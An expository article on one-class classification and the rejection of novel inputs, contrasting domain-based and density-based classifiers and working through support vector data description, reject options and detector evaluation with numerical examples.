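# Domain-based and density-based classifiers, and the rejection of inputs that belong to no known class

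## What a classifier does with an input unlike its training data

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A machine learning system learns this rule from labelled examples, because for many tasks nobody can write down explicit criteria. *One-class classification* (Tax, 2001), a doctoral thesis from Delft, introduces the problem with a collection of apples and pears. Two measurements of each fruit, such as width and weight, give its position on a plot, and a two-class classifier is a line that separates the apples from the pears. In Tax's drawing, the line separates all the ordinary fruit correctly. But one strange apple lies far from the other fruit, on the pear side of the line, so the classifier labels it a pear. It would also label a stone as an apple or a pear, because every point on the plot lies on one side of the line or the other.

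Tax also draws a closed curve around the fruit and labels any point outside it "neither". The curve is a one-class classifier, a rule learned from examples of one class that accepts or rejects each new input. Inputs that belong to the class are called targets, and all others are called outliers. Here the class is apples and pears together, but one could also draw a separate curve around each kind of fruit.

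The hard part is deciding where to put the curve. Researchers have based that decision either on the region that the examples occupy or on how probable each input is.

### Describing inputs and classes

A feature vector is the list of numbers that describes an input, and each feature vector is a point in feature space. Both approaches rely on what Tax calls the continuity assumption, that two objects close together in feature space also resemble each other in real life. Without it, a handful of examples would carry no information about the points around them.

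The class-conditional density p(x|class) describes how probability spreads over inputs x within one class. For a continuous measurement it is a probability per unit of length, area or volume, so only its total over a region is a probability. The prior P(class) is the share of inputs that come from the class, before anyone has measured anything. The posterior P(class|x) is the probability of the class once x is known. Bayes' rule connects them. For two classes A and B,

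P(A|x) = p(x|A) P(A) / [ p(x|A) P(A) + p(x|B) P(B) ].

A density-based classifier estimates the density of each class and usually picks the class with the largest posterior probability. If the densities and priors are right and all mistakes are equally serious, no other rule makes fewer errors. Tax adds that the true densities are known only for artificial data.

A class domain is the bounded region in which members of a class can lie, regardless of how often they occur there. *Domain based classification* (Duin and Pekalska, 2016) gives each class a function that equals 1 where the class accepts an input and 0 elsewhere. Domains may overlap, and an input may be accepted by one class, several, or none.

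A density can also supply a boundary. A density level set contains all inputs whose density is at or above a chosen threshold. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) set the threshold by choosing a level α and taking the smallest level set that holds at least 1 − α of the probability. For the standard normal distribution and α = 0.05, this set is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. Inputs outside the interval have a density above zero but below the threshold.

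A domain-based classifier describes a class by the region where its members can lie, so its training examples must cover that region but can do so in any proportions. A density-based classifier also describes how often members lie in each part of the region, so the frequencies in its training examples must match those of the inputs it receives in use.

### A confident answer far from both classes

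Suppose a classifier uses a single feature, x, which is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in each of two classes. The mean is 0 in class A and 4 in class B, and the classes are equally common. The classifier then receives an input with x = 12.

Classes A and B have equal priors and normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 4. A normal density with mean m and standard deviation 1 is exp(−(x − m)²/2)/√(2π), so the natural logarithm of the ratio of B's posterior to A's is [x² − (x − 4)²]/2 = 4x − 8. At x = 12 this is 40, so B is e⁴⁰ (about 2 × 10¹⁷) times as probable as A, and its posterior is almost exactly 1. Yet 12 is eight standard deviations from B's mean, where B's density is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

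| Input x | Density under A | Density under B | Posterior of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.00013 | 0.40 | 0.9997 |
| 12 | 2 × 10⁻³² | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

An input at x = 4, the most typical value for class B, gets a lower posterior for B than the outlier at x = 12, and the posterior keeps rising as x moves further out. This happens because the denominator in Bayes' rule sums over only the known classes. At x = 12 that sum is tiny, and dividing by it removes the evidence that the input is unusual. The resulting posterior compares A with B but does not measure whether either class fits the input.

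If A and B really were the only possible sources, an input at 12 would be an extraordinarily rare member of B, and the posterior would be correct. The mistake is assuming that the list of classes is complete. Suppose the model also includes a third class, "anything else", with a prior of one in a million and a density spread evenly from −1000 to 1000. This class takes more than 99.999% of the posterior at x = 12, but only a few parts in a billion at x = 4. A very small prior for unknown inputs is therefore enough to change the classification at x = 12, but someone has to choose their density, and the training data for A and B don't show what it should be.

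The same gap exists in neural networks, which usually output probabilities over the known classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network that separates cats from dogs and receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane shares a feature that distinguishes one animal from the other, the network may confidently label it a cat or a dog, and nothing in its training discouraged that. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random pixels to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. A recent proposal, *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026), therefore makes acceptance depend on more than the classifier's confidence. Among other conditions, the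 input must lie close enough to training examples of the class the classifier picked.

### Ambiguity and novelty

A classifier can reject an input because two or more known classes fit it about equally well (ambiguity rejection) or because it is unlike the training data (novelty rejection). In the example above, the level set that holds 99% of class A runs from −2.58 to 2.58, and the one for class B runs from 1.42 to 6.58. The input x = 2 is ambiguous because it lies in both sets, and x = 12 is novel because it lies in neither. A rule that uses only the largest posterior, such as Chow's classic reject rule, rejects x = 2 but accepts x = 12.

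*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces ambiguity and novelty to different causes. Ambiguity arises where classes overlap in feature space. If some apples and some pears have the same width and weight, measuring more fruit will not separate them, though another measurement might. The paper also counts as ambiguous the regions where the model is too simple for the true relationship, such as a straight line fitted to a curved border, and more data of the same kind does not fix that either. Novelty arises because no training set covers every situation. A sensor may break, conditions may change after training, or someone may construct an input to mislead the classifier. A separate filter can handle novelty before the classifier runs, since it needs only the input and the training data. Ambiguity depends on how the known classes compare, so Hendrickx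 and colleagues tie its rejection to the classifier's own output.

Researchers define "unlike the training data" in different ways. Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as a point of low density, and *AP-OOD* (2026) uses the same definition for text given to language models. Li and colleagues define an out-of-distribution (OOD) input as one from a source other than the one that produced the training data. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a distribution of cats, where a dog comes from another source, while a LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, comes from a low-density part of the same distribution. A density threshold high enough to exclude the dog may also exclude the LaPerm. Ruff and colleagues treat both as anomalies because the methods for finding them are essentially the same, but the distinction matters a good deal for a system that has to work for rare breeds.

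### The four outcomes of a one-class decision

A one-class decision can come out in four ways.

| | Input is a target | Input is an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule accepts** | correct acceptance | false acceptance |
| **Rule rejects** | false rejection | correct rejection |

The false rejection rate is the share of target-class members that the system rejects. We can estimate it by counting rejections among held-out examples of that class. The false acceptance rate is the share of outliers that the system accepts. Target examples alone give no information about this rate, and they are often the only data available. Tax gives the example of machine monitoring, where readings from a healthy machine are easy to collect, but a full set of fault readings would require wrecking the machine in every possible way.

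If class B above is the target and the rule accepts values from 1.42 to 6.58, the false rejection rate is 1%. With the same rule and training data, the share of outliers accepted depends on how the outliers are distributed. It is about 13% if they are spread evenly between −20 and 20, practically zero if they follow a normal distribution with mean 12 and standard deviation 1, and about 72% if the mean is 6 instead.

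Minimising false rejections alone produces a classifier that accepts every input. Preventing this requires an assumption about outliers, and Tax assumes that they are spread uniformly around the targets. The rate of accepted outliers is then proportional to the volume inside the boundary, so the best boundary is the tightest one that still admits the desired share of targets. Under the same assumption, the posterior of the target class increases with p(x|target), which justifies using a threshold on the density. Ruff and colleagues point out that several well-known methods rely on the uniform assumption implicitly. Tax acknowledges that if real outliers cluster in some region, another boundary would do better, and that this can't be checked without examples of them.

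Randomly scattered points are of little use as artificial outliers in high dimensions. Tax compares a ball with the cube that just encloses it. The ball fills 79% of the cube in two dimensions, about a quarter of one percent in ten, and roughly two parts in a hundred million in twenty. Nearly every random point then misses the target region, so a loose boundary seems to reject outliers as well as a tight one.

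The obvious remedy is to collect some real outliers and train on them as an extra class, which works to the extent that later outliers resemble the collected ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network recognised bottles and cans as outliers but could not reliably recognise hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

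Theoretical results also show that some assumption is unavoidable. Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved several impossibility theorems for learning to detect outliers whose classes are absent from training. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that the task can remain impossible even when targets and outliers do not overlap, because infinitely many arrangements of the two are consistent with any finite sample. The task becomes possible if there is a guaranteed minimum gap between the two regions, or if the regions are disjoint and the density varies smoothly. If the target region also has a known maximum diameter, one can state in advance how many examples are enough. Each of these guarantees depends on a condition that the training data cannot confirm.

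### Measuring a detector

Most detectors give each input a novelty score, which is higher for stranger inputs, and reject any input whose score reaches a threshold. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a recent introduction, presents this as the basic form of the task and notes that the score need not be a probability. Lowering the threshold means accepting fewer outliers but also rejecting more genuine members.

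Researchers commonly compare detectors without choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of outliers rejected against the share of targets rejected as the threshold moves. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this area equals the chance that a randomly drawn outlier gets a higher novelty score than a randomly drawn target, with ties counting one half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Papers differ on what "false positive rate" means. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* it is the share of targets flagged as outliers, while in Li and colleagues' paper it is the share of outliers accepted as targets. "False rejection rate" is a clearer name for the share of targets flagged as outliers.

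An AUROC depends on the outliers used to compute it, and it can make a detector look better than it is. In the example above, with distance from 4 as the score, outliers centred on 6 give a respectable AUROC of about 0.86, yet the detector accepts 72% of them at a false rejection rate of 1%. Tax's summary measure computes the area only over thresholds that reject between 5% and 50% of targets, because a description that rejects more than half of its class is of little use.

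How well a score detects novel inputs also depends on which known-class inputs they are compared with. Li and colleagues took photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, that show several objects and so have several correct labels. They compared these with photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes, using scores based on how uncertain a trained network was about the label. The scores barely distinguished the ambiguous photographs from the novel ones, with an AUROC of only around 0.6.

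## The argument for estimating the region a class occupies

Duin and Pekalska argue that designers often cannot train a density-based classifier on examples in the proportions it will meet in use, and that they should then estimate class domains instead. They make this argument in *Domain based classification*, which they wrote in 2005 and posted, still unpublished, in 2016.

### Examples that cover a class in the wrong proportions

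Training examples can't always be collected in the proportions a classifier will meet in use. A face detector has to learn what both faces and other pictures look like, but its designers may not know where people will use it, so they can't collect non-faces in the right proportions. In machine diagnostics, engineers often have to cause faults on purpose to get examples, and the mix of faults they cause may not match the mix that occurs in service. In geological exploration, a company may have plenty of samples from one area, while the next area has an entirely different distribution and is too expensive to sample.

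Duin and Pekalska assume instead that the examples are representative of the domain. Every object that could turn up must have a reasonably similar object in the sample S, so the largest gap,

d_max = max over possible objects x of ( min over s in S of d(x, s) ),

must be small, where d is the distance between two objects. Frequencies play no part in this. As they point out, someone learning to tell Rembrandt from Velázquez gains nothing from a second copy of the same painting, and may gain more from unusual or borderline paintings than from typical ones.

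This assumption is easier to meet than the usual one because an expert can pick the examples by hand, in any proportions, but harder because the examples must include the class's rare members. A random sample of a thousand has about a 90% chance of missing a variety that makes up one in ten thousand members of the class. Missing it hardly affects an average error rate, but it leaves part of the domain without examples. Nobody can calculate d_max from the sample alone, because it depends on all possible objects.

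### Centres and extremes instead of averages

Any average over training examples depends on how often each kind of example occurs. Suppose a class has four examples, described by a single feature, at 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.3. Their mean is 1.5. Adding a hundred copies of 1.0 to the training set lowers the mean to 1.02.

Duin and Pekalska replace the mean with the class centre, the point whose distance to the farthest example is as small as possible. Here it is 1.65, halfway between the two extremes, and adding more copies of 1.0 does not move it. With more features, it is the centre of the smallest ball that holds all the examples. A method called support vector data description can find this ball.

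They rework several standard methods in the same way. The nearest-mean classifier, which assigns an input to the class with the closest mean, becomes a nearest-centre classifier. Fisher's criterion rates a feature by how far apart it puts two classes relative to their spread, and they measure that spread by each class's squared range instead of its variance. They also propose training neural networks to reduce the largest error on the training set instead of the usual average squared error.

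The nearest-centre rule is the best possible by their standard if the class domains are balls of the same size, and it does worse when they are not. For example, if one class occupies the interval from 0 to 2 and another the interval from 3 to 9, the centres are 1 and 6 and the border falls at 3.5, so the rule assigns members of the second class between 3 and 3.5 to the first.

The rule also gives every input a label, however far away it is, so the domains must be used to reject novel inputs. If an input lies outside every domain but the application requires a label, Duin and Pekalska choose the class with the nearest domain boundary.

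### Judging a classifier by its worst mistake

An error rate is an average too, so it is only meaningful if the test set has the right frequencies. Duin and Pekalska therefore score a classifier by a single test object, the one it handles worst. Let y(x) be +1 or −1 according to the true class of x, and let f(x) be the signed distance from x to the decision boundary. The score on a test set S is

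η = min over x in S of y(x) f(x).

The product is positive for a correctly classified object and negative for a misclassified one. If the classifier makes no mistakes, η is the distance from the boundary to the closest test object, and if it does make mistakes, η measures how far the worst misclassified object lies on the wrong side. The classifier with the higher η is better.

Ranking classifiers by η can reverse their order by error rate. Suppose one classifier makes a single error, 3 units beyond the boundary, and another makes ten errors, each 0.1 units beyond it. The first has the lower error rate, but the second has the higher η (−0.1 compared with −3). Duin and Pekalska reason that an object slightly on the wrong side was hard to classify anyway, whereas an object far on the wrong side means that something is seriously wrong with the boundary.

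A domain-based approach cannot estimate how often the classifier will fail. It also cannot estimate how often users will see false rejections if the test examples cover the class but don't match its frequencies, because the fraction rejected in the test will not reflect the rate in use.

There may be no formula for the distance from a test object to a curved boundary, but the distance can be approximated. Many points are scattered around the test objects and labelled by the classifier. For each test object, the nearest points with a different label are found. Repeatedly halving the line between the object and each of those points locates the boundary, and the shortest distance is kept.

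### Hard and soft margins

A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin on both sides. The hard-margin version puts every training example on the correct side and makes the distance to the closest one as large as possible, which is the criterion η applied to the training set. Only the closest examples, called support vectors, determine the boundary. If class A consists of the four examples above and the nearest example of class B is at 4.3, the boundary is at 3.3, halfway between 2.3 and 4.3. Adding a hundred copies of 1.0 or more examples of B at 6 or 7 doesn't move it. Duin and Pekalska therefore call this classifier truly domain-based.

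When the classes overlap, no boundary puts every example on the correct side, and the usual remedy is a soft margin. Each example i gets a slack ξᵢ, which is zero if the example lies on the correct side and outside the margin, and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. The machine then minimises

‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ,

where a small ‖w‖ means a wide margin and C is the price of slack. Frequencies enter through the sum. A misclassified example with a slack of 2 adds 2C to the total, and a hundred more copies of it add another 200C, so the boundary may shift to accommodate them. In *Structural Inference of Sensor-Based Measurements* (2006), Duin and Pekalska describe the result as a mixture of statistics and geometry.

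For overlapping classes, they propose instead a "negative margin" machine, which minimises the distance by which the worst training example is misclassified. They acknowledge that it is unpopular among statisticians because one bad example can decide the whole boundary. Another difficulty affects even the hard margin. Support vector machines draw curved boundaries with a kernel, a function that implicitly moves the data into another space. The margin is then as wide as possible in that space, not in the original one, where the distances had a meaning.

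A hard-margin machine ignores frequencies, but it doesn't describe where a class ends. In the example with the boundary at 3.3, it labels an input at 1,000 as B.

### A region made of balls

The simplest closed region that Duin and Pekalska propose is a union of balls. Around each training example of a class they draw a ball of radius h, and the class domain is everything inside at least one ball. They choose h by leaving out one example at a time and taking the smallest radius at which the balls around the other examples still cover it. That radius equals the largest distance from any example to its nearest neighbour:

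h = maxᵢ min_{l≠i} ‖xᵢ − xₗ‖.

For the four examples, the largest of these distances is 0.8, from 2.3 to 1.5.

| Example | Distance to nearest neighbour | Interval within 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 to 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 to 2.3 |
| 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 to 3.1 |

Together the intervals cover every value from 0.2 to 3.1, which is the estimated domain. The classifier accepts an input at 2.8 and rejects one at 12.

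Adding a hundred extra copies of 1.0 changes neither the radius nor the domain, but it does change a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on each example and averages the bumps. If each bump is a normal density with standard deviation 0.1, almost all of the density at 2.3 comes from the example at 2.3 itself. That example's share of the training set falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 104, so the density there drops from about 1.0 to 0.038. The level set that holds 95% of the probability includes 2.3 before the copies are added but not afterwards.

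Whether that is a mistake depends on where the copies came from. If values near 1.0 really are that common in the class, rejecting inputs near 2.3 affects few of its members. But if someone happened to record the same object a hundred times, the density-based rule rejects a legitimate part of the class only because of how the data were collected.

Repeating an example can still change the union of balls. A single copy of 2.3 gives that example a neighbour at distance zero, so the radius shrinks to 0.3 and the domain splits into two pieces, from 0.7 to 1.8 and from 2.0 to 2.6. Duin and Pekalska note that copies can be removed without loss, and this estimate requires removing them first. But a new example at 2.31, which isn't a copy, would shrink the radius just as much. The estimate therefore depends a little on how examples bunch together, at least when the isolated ones acquire close neighbours.

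### Five classifiers on banana-shaped data

Duin and Pekalska tested five domain-based classifiers on artificial data with two features and two slightly overlapping, banana-shaped classes. They trained on up to 50 examples per class, adding to the smaller training sets to make the larger ones, and computed η on a fixed test set of 200 examples per class. They repeated this ten times and averaged the scores.

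Because the classes overlap, the worst test object was always on the wrong side and all the scores were negative. A decision tree, which splits the data on one feature at a time, and the negative-margin machine with a cubic kernel did best. The nearest-centre classifier and the linear negative-margin machine came next, with similar scores. The domain version of Fisher's discriminant was clearly the worst, and the researchers suspect that it is sensitive to every point on the edge of a class, including those that face away from the other class.

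Part of the decision tree's score may come from the scoring method. A tree can give tiny regions the wrong label, and the scattered points used to find the boundary may all miss those regions. The larger limitation is that all five classifiers are domain-based. The experiment shows that such classifiers can be built and that they improve with more data, but it doesn't compare them with density-based ones. Tax had already run a comparison with unrepresentative training data in the 2001 thesis.

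### Can a better description remove the overlap?

If an input lies in the domains of both apples and pears, the domains alone don't determine its label. The sensible label depends on which fruit is more common in that region, so the classifier needs densities. In *The Science of Pattern Recognition*, Duin and Pekalska therefore restrict sampling by domain to classes that do not overlap.

This sounds like a severe restriction, but they hold that most overlap arises because features discard information, so that objects anyone could tell apart by looking land on the same point. Duin, Pekalska and colleagues (2004), in *The dissimilarity representation, a basis for a domain-based pattern recognition?*, propose comparing whole objects instead. They compute a dissimilarity between pairs of raw measurements, such as two images, and describe each object by its dissimilarities to a set of examples.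 The classes then stay apart under five assumptions:

1. No physical object belongs to more than one class.
2. The raw measurements preserve this separation. One check is whether people can still label the objects correctly from an image on a screen.
3. An object has zero dissimilarity to itself, and objects from different classes have a dissimilarity of at least some δ > 0.
4. The dissimilarity changes continuously with conditions such as lighting or a slight rotation, and noise never makes two measurements of the same object differ by δ or more.
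5. Storing the measurements in digital form preserves the gap.

A classifier as simple as the nearest-neighbor rule therefore makes no errors once every possible object has an example of its own class less than δ away. Every example of the other class is at least δ away, so the object's nearest example must have the right label.

In *Zero-error dissimilarity based classifiers*, Duin and Pekalska (2016) set out to prove that a classifier with zero error exists, and sketched an argument that a finite training set is enough to build one. They wrote the paper in 2003, but it was turned down because the result was considered obvious. To show that a finite set is enough, they assume that every object depends on a limited number of parameters, such as angle and brightness, each with a bounded range. The set can still be enormous. If ten values of each parameter are enough to leave no gap, two parameters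 require a hundred examples and ten parameters require ten billion.

The rule also rejects an object if no members of either class lie within some distance ε, smaller than δ, or if members of both classes do. But an object that belongs to neither class still gets the label A if it lies within ε of class A but not of class B. The zero-error guarantee covers only members of A and B, not novel inputs.

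Some classes overlap under any dissimilarity measure because the same observation can carry two labels. One person's handwritten 7 can be identical to another's 1. *The recognition task*, a post on Duin and Pekalska's website 37 Steps, adds cases where the label depends on something the observation does not contain, such as the letter a writer meant to write or the disease a patient will develop later. A pathologist may also label the same difficult microscope image differently on different days.

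Overlap can also return when a practical system compares each input with a fixed set of reference objects. Duin and Pekalska point out that two different objects may have the same distances to all of them. With two reference points on a plane, for instance, every point off the line through them has a mirror image on the other side at the same distances. Adding reference objects makes such coincidences rarer but also makes each input's description longer.

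The same website post concludes that, for separable classes, examples close to the class boundaries are sufficient and an expert can select them. This works for telling two classes apart, but to reject novel inputs, the expert would also need examples along the outer edge of each class, including sides with no other class nearby.

### Small changes that do and do not matter

All of this assumes that a small enough change to an object leaves it in its class. In a post on 37 Steps, Duin distinguishes classes for which this is true from classes for which it isn't. A chair with a scratch, for example, is still a chair. Duin calls such classes open, by analogy with an open interval, in which the immediate neighbours of every point are also in the interval.

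In a medical questionnaire or a record of commands given to a computer, by contrast, one changed answer or bit can turn a healthy patient's record into a sick patient's, or a normal session into an intrusion. Duin calls these classes closed. Some of their members lie on the border, so the smallest possible change takes them across it. The post recommends decision trees, explicit rules or discrete probabilities for them, and advises against neural networks and even support vector machines, because the classifier has to follow the border exactly. A union of balls would have the same trouble, since any radius large enough to reach the neighbouring records would also take in records from the other class.

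### Detecting disease from spectra of the mouth

The most substantial experiment with real data used spectra of the light that the lining of the mouth gives off when illuminated. Duin and colleagues had 856 spectra from healthy people and 132 from patients with diseased tissue, taken at 11 places in the mouth. They trained a one-class classifier on 60% of the healthy spectra, tested it on the remaining healthy spectra and the diseased ones, and averaged the results over 30 random splits.

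In *One-Class LP Classifiers for Dissimilarity Representations*, Pekalska, Tax and Duin (2002) present a classifier that uses linear programming to describe the target class by its dissimilarities to just a few examples. They tried five ways of measuring how different two spectra are, then four ways of merging the five measures into one.

| Dissimilarity between spectra | AUROC |
|---|---|
| City-block distance (sum of absolute differences) | 0.723 |
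| City-block distance between first derivatives | 0.720 |
| City-block distance between second derivatives | 0.782 |
| Angle between spectra | 0.751 |
| Bhattacharyya distance (treats spectra as distributions) | 0.681 |
| All five, averaged | 0.931 |
| All five, combined by a product rule | 0.936 |
| All five, minimum | 0.850 |
| All five, maximum | 0.841 |

In *Combining Dissimilarity-Based One-Class Classifiers* (Pekalska, Skurichina and Duin, 2004), averaging the dissimilarity measures or combining them by the product rule raised the AUROC from at most 0.78 to about 0.93. The resulting classifier needed only about five healthy spectra on average for comparison. Merging the outputs of separate classifiers also beat the best single measure but required more computation.

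The large improvement came entirely from changing how the objects were described, since the classifier and the spectra stayed the same. This supports the claim that the choice of dissimilarity matters a great deal, but it is weaker support for the claim that overlap disappears. At an AUC of 0.936, a randomly chosen diseased spectrum still looks less unusual than a randomly chosen healthy one about 6% of the time. Duin and colleagues also report that an earlier attempt to reach zero test error failed on an artificial problem they had thought was simple.

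### What the approach requires

The designer has to remove outliers, meaning bad training examples such as faulty measurements, before training, because methods built on extremes have no protection against them. If the four examples above included a stray reading at 10, its nearest neighbour would be 7.7 away, and the union of balls would stretch from −6.7 to 17.7 and accept the input at 12. The criterion η is equally vulnerable, because the worst test object may be an invalid measurement that should be ignored.

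Duin and Pekalska concede that identifying bad training examples requires information about the distribution, which is awkward for a method meant to do without it. They later answer that an expert who selects the training set by hand can leave these examples out. That is reasonable for a few hundred fruit or spectra, but much less so for a training set too large for anyone to look through.

Distances between examples must also be meaningful. If we describe fruit by width in centimetres and weight in grams, a difference of one gram counts as much as a difference of one centimetre. Switching from grams to kilograms changes the nearest neighbours, the shape of the union of balls, and possibly which of two classifiers has the better η. Posterior probabilities computed from the true densities do not depend on the units.

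Finally, several of the optimisation problems are intractable. Ideally, a domain boundary would stay close to the training examples on all sides while keeping some minimum distance from each of them. Duin and Pekalska formalise this, but the minimum distance makes the problem non-convex, so a search can get stuck in a solution that is not the best one. They consider the problem unmanageable even for fairly simple shapes. They presented their classifiers as first proposals and wrote that much research remained before the approach would be ready for applications. They did not complete that research themselves, and in *Welcome to 37 Steps* (2026) they write that pattern recognition was an important part of their work until about ten years ago.

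## How a boundary is fitted around a class

Vladimir Vapnik, a co-inventor of the support vector machine, advised against solving a general problem as a step toward a more specific one, because the general problem may need more data. Tax applies this advice to one-class classification. A density estimate has to be accurate throughout feature space, whereas accepting or rejecting an input only requires knowing which side of a boundary it lies on. Methods that fit the boundary directly should therefore need fewer examples. But they depend heavily on the distances between inputs being meaningful, and their output is not a probability.

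### The smallest sphere around the examples

The best-known method of this kind is support vector data description (SVDD), which Tax and Duin introduced in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors* (1999). It encloses the examples of a class in the smallest possible sphere, with centre a and radius R. Because one faulty example could make that sphere enormous, SVDD allows examples to lie outside it at a price. Each example xᵢ has a slack ξᵢ, which is zero unless the example is outside, and SVDD minimises

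R² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

A large C keeps every example inside, and a small C gives a smaller sphere that leaves some of them out.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier to each constraint. Here αᵢ ≥ 0 goes with the limit on the distance of example i, and γᵢ ≥ 0 with the condition that its slack is not negative. Together they give a single function, the Lagrangian:

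L = R² + C Σ ξᵢ − Σ αᵢ (R² + ξᵢ − ‖xᵢ − a‖²) − Σ γᵢ ξᵢ.

At the solution, the derivatives of L with respect to R, a and each ξᵢ are zero, which gives three conditions:

1. Σ αᵢ = 1.
2. a = Σ αᵢ xᵢ, so the centre is a weighted average of the examples.
3. αᵢ = C − γᵢ. Since γᵢ cannot be negative, each weight αᵢ lies between 0 and C.

Substituting these conditions into L removes R, a and the slacks. What remains is the dual problem, which is to choose the weights that maximise

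Σᵢ αᵢ (xᵢ·xᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ)

while keeping them between 0 and C and making them add up to 1. Standard software for quadratic programming can do this.

An example inside the sphere gets weight 0, one on the surface gets a weight between 0 and C, and one outside gets exactly C. The examples with positive weights are the support vectors. R is the distance from the centre to any support vector on the surface, and the classifier accepts a new input z if

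‖z − a‖² = z·z − 2 Σᵢ αᵢ (z·xᵢ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ) ≤ R².

Suppose the examples are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.5), and C = 1, which is large enough to keep all of them inside. Their inner products with themselves are 0, 4 and 1.25, and the only other product that isn't zero is 2, between the second and third. The dual problem is to maximise

4α₂ + 1.25α₃ − 4α₂² − 1.25α₃² − 4α₂α₃.

If α₃ = 0, the maximum is at α₂ = ½, where the expression equals 1. Moving a little weight from the first example to the third lowers this value at a rate of 0.75 per unit of weight, so the weights are ½, ½ and 0. The centre is (1, 0) and the radius is 1. The third example lies 0.5 from the centre, and deleting it would not change the sphere.

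A sphere extends equally far in every direction, whether or not the class does, so this one accepts an input at (1, −0.9) even though no example lies below the horizontal axis.

### Examples left outside

Because the weights add up to 1 and every example outside the sphere has weight C, at most 1/C examples can be outside. If C is below 1/N, where N is the number of examples, the weights cannot add up to 1. With three examples and C = 0.4, the two end points can no longer have all the weight. The weights become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the centre moves to (1, 0.1), and the radius drops to 0.4, so both end points fall outside.

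With C = 1, the frequency of examples does not affect SVDD, so a hundred extra copies of (0, 0) would not change the sphere. Frequency matters if the designer sets C so that up to a tenth of the examples may lie outside. The sphere then still contains all three original examples, but adding the hundred copies shrinks it to a radius of about 0.3 beside (0, 0), which excludes both (2, 0) and (1, 0.5). Each example adds its own slack to the sum, as in a soft-margin support vector machine, so only the version without slack is strictly domain-based.

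Tax and Duin also use the support vectors to estimate the false rejection rate, which they take to be the share of training examples that are support vectors. Removing an example from inside the sphere and training again gives the same sphere, which would accept that example, while removing a support vector usually gives a smaller sphere that rejects it. In the example with C = 1 the estimate is two-thirds, because three examples are far too few to locate the edge of a class. Tax warns that the estimate can be far off if the training examples cover the right region but in different proportions from the inputs met in use.

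If a few real outliers are available, they can help tighten the boundary. Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, require outliers to lie outside the sphere, just as targets must lie inside it.

### Bending the sphere with a kernel

Few classes are round, so SVDD often needs a boundary that isn't a sphere. The dual problem and the acceptance test use the examples only through inner products, so one can replace each product x·y with a kernel K(x, y), the inner product of x and y after some mapping into another space. SVDD then finds a sphere in that space, which can correspond to a non-spherical boundary in the original space.

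Tax prefers the Gaussian kernel, K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/s²), where s is its width. Polynomial kernels did worse in the thesis because the examples farthest from the origin dominated the result, and the boundary took in large areas without any examples. With a Gaussian kernel, K(z, z) is always 1, and the acceptance test simplifies to

Σ αᵢ exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖²/s²) ≥ t,

where t is the value of the sum at a support vector on the boundary. In other words, the method places a bump of height αᵢ on each support vector and accepts inputs where the bumps add up to enough.

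This weighted sum of bumps closely resembles a kernel density estimate (or Parzen estimate), in which all the bumps have equal weight. If the bump width s is much smaller than the distances between examples, the bumps barely overlap, all the weights approach 1/N, and the sum becomes a Parzen estimate. If s is much larger than those distances, the result approaches the ordinary sphere. At widths in between, weight shifts from examples in the interior to those near the edge.

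The table shows this for the three examples above, still with C = 1. It also gives the decision for two new inputs. The input (0.5, 0.25) is halfway between the first and third examples, and (1, −0.5) is the mirror image of the third.

| Description | Weights of (0, 0) and (2, 0) | Weight of (1, 0.5) | Input (0.5, 0.25) | Input (1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, s = 0.5 | 0.334 each | 0.332 | rejects | rejects |
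| Gaussian kernel, s = 1 | 0.381 each | 0.238 | accepts | rejects |
| Gaussian kernel, s = 2 | 0.5 each | 0 | accepts | accepts |
| Ordinary sphere | 0.5 each | 0 | accepts | accepts |

At s = 0.5, the accepted region is only three tiny areas around the examples, and the classifier would reject nearly every new member of the class. At s = 1, the region follows the bent shape of the three points. At s = 2, it is an oval that no longer reflects the third example.

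The bound C has a similar effect on the weights. If C = 1/N, every weight must equal 1/N for the total to reach 1, so the sum is a Parzen estimate whatever the width. With C = 1 and a moderate width, the sum has the same form but is not a density estimate. Adding a thousand examples in the interior of the class would raise a density estimate there, but SVDD would give them no weight and the score would not change.

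Tax chooses s by starting near the smallest distance between neighbouring examples and widening the kernel until the share of support vectors falls to the desired false rejection rate. Tax tested the estimate behind this procedure ten times on a banana-shaped class in two dimensions, with 50 training examples and 250 test examples. At all widths, the share of support vectors stayed close to the share of test examples rejected. At the largest widths, about three support vectors remained and the classifier rejected about 6% of the test examples, so a lower rate requires more than 50 training examples. In five dimensions, the minimum was about five support vectors, or 10% of the training examples.

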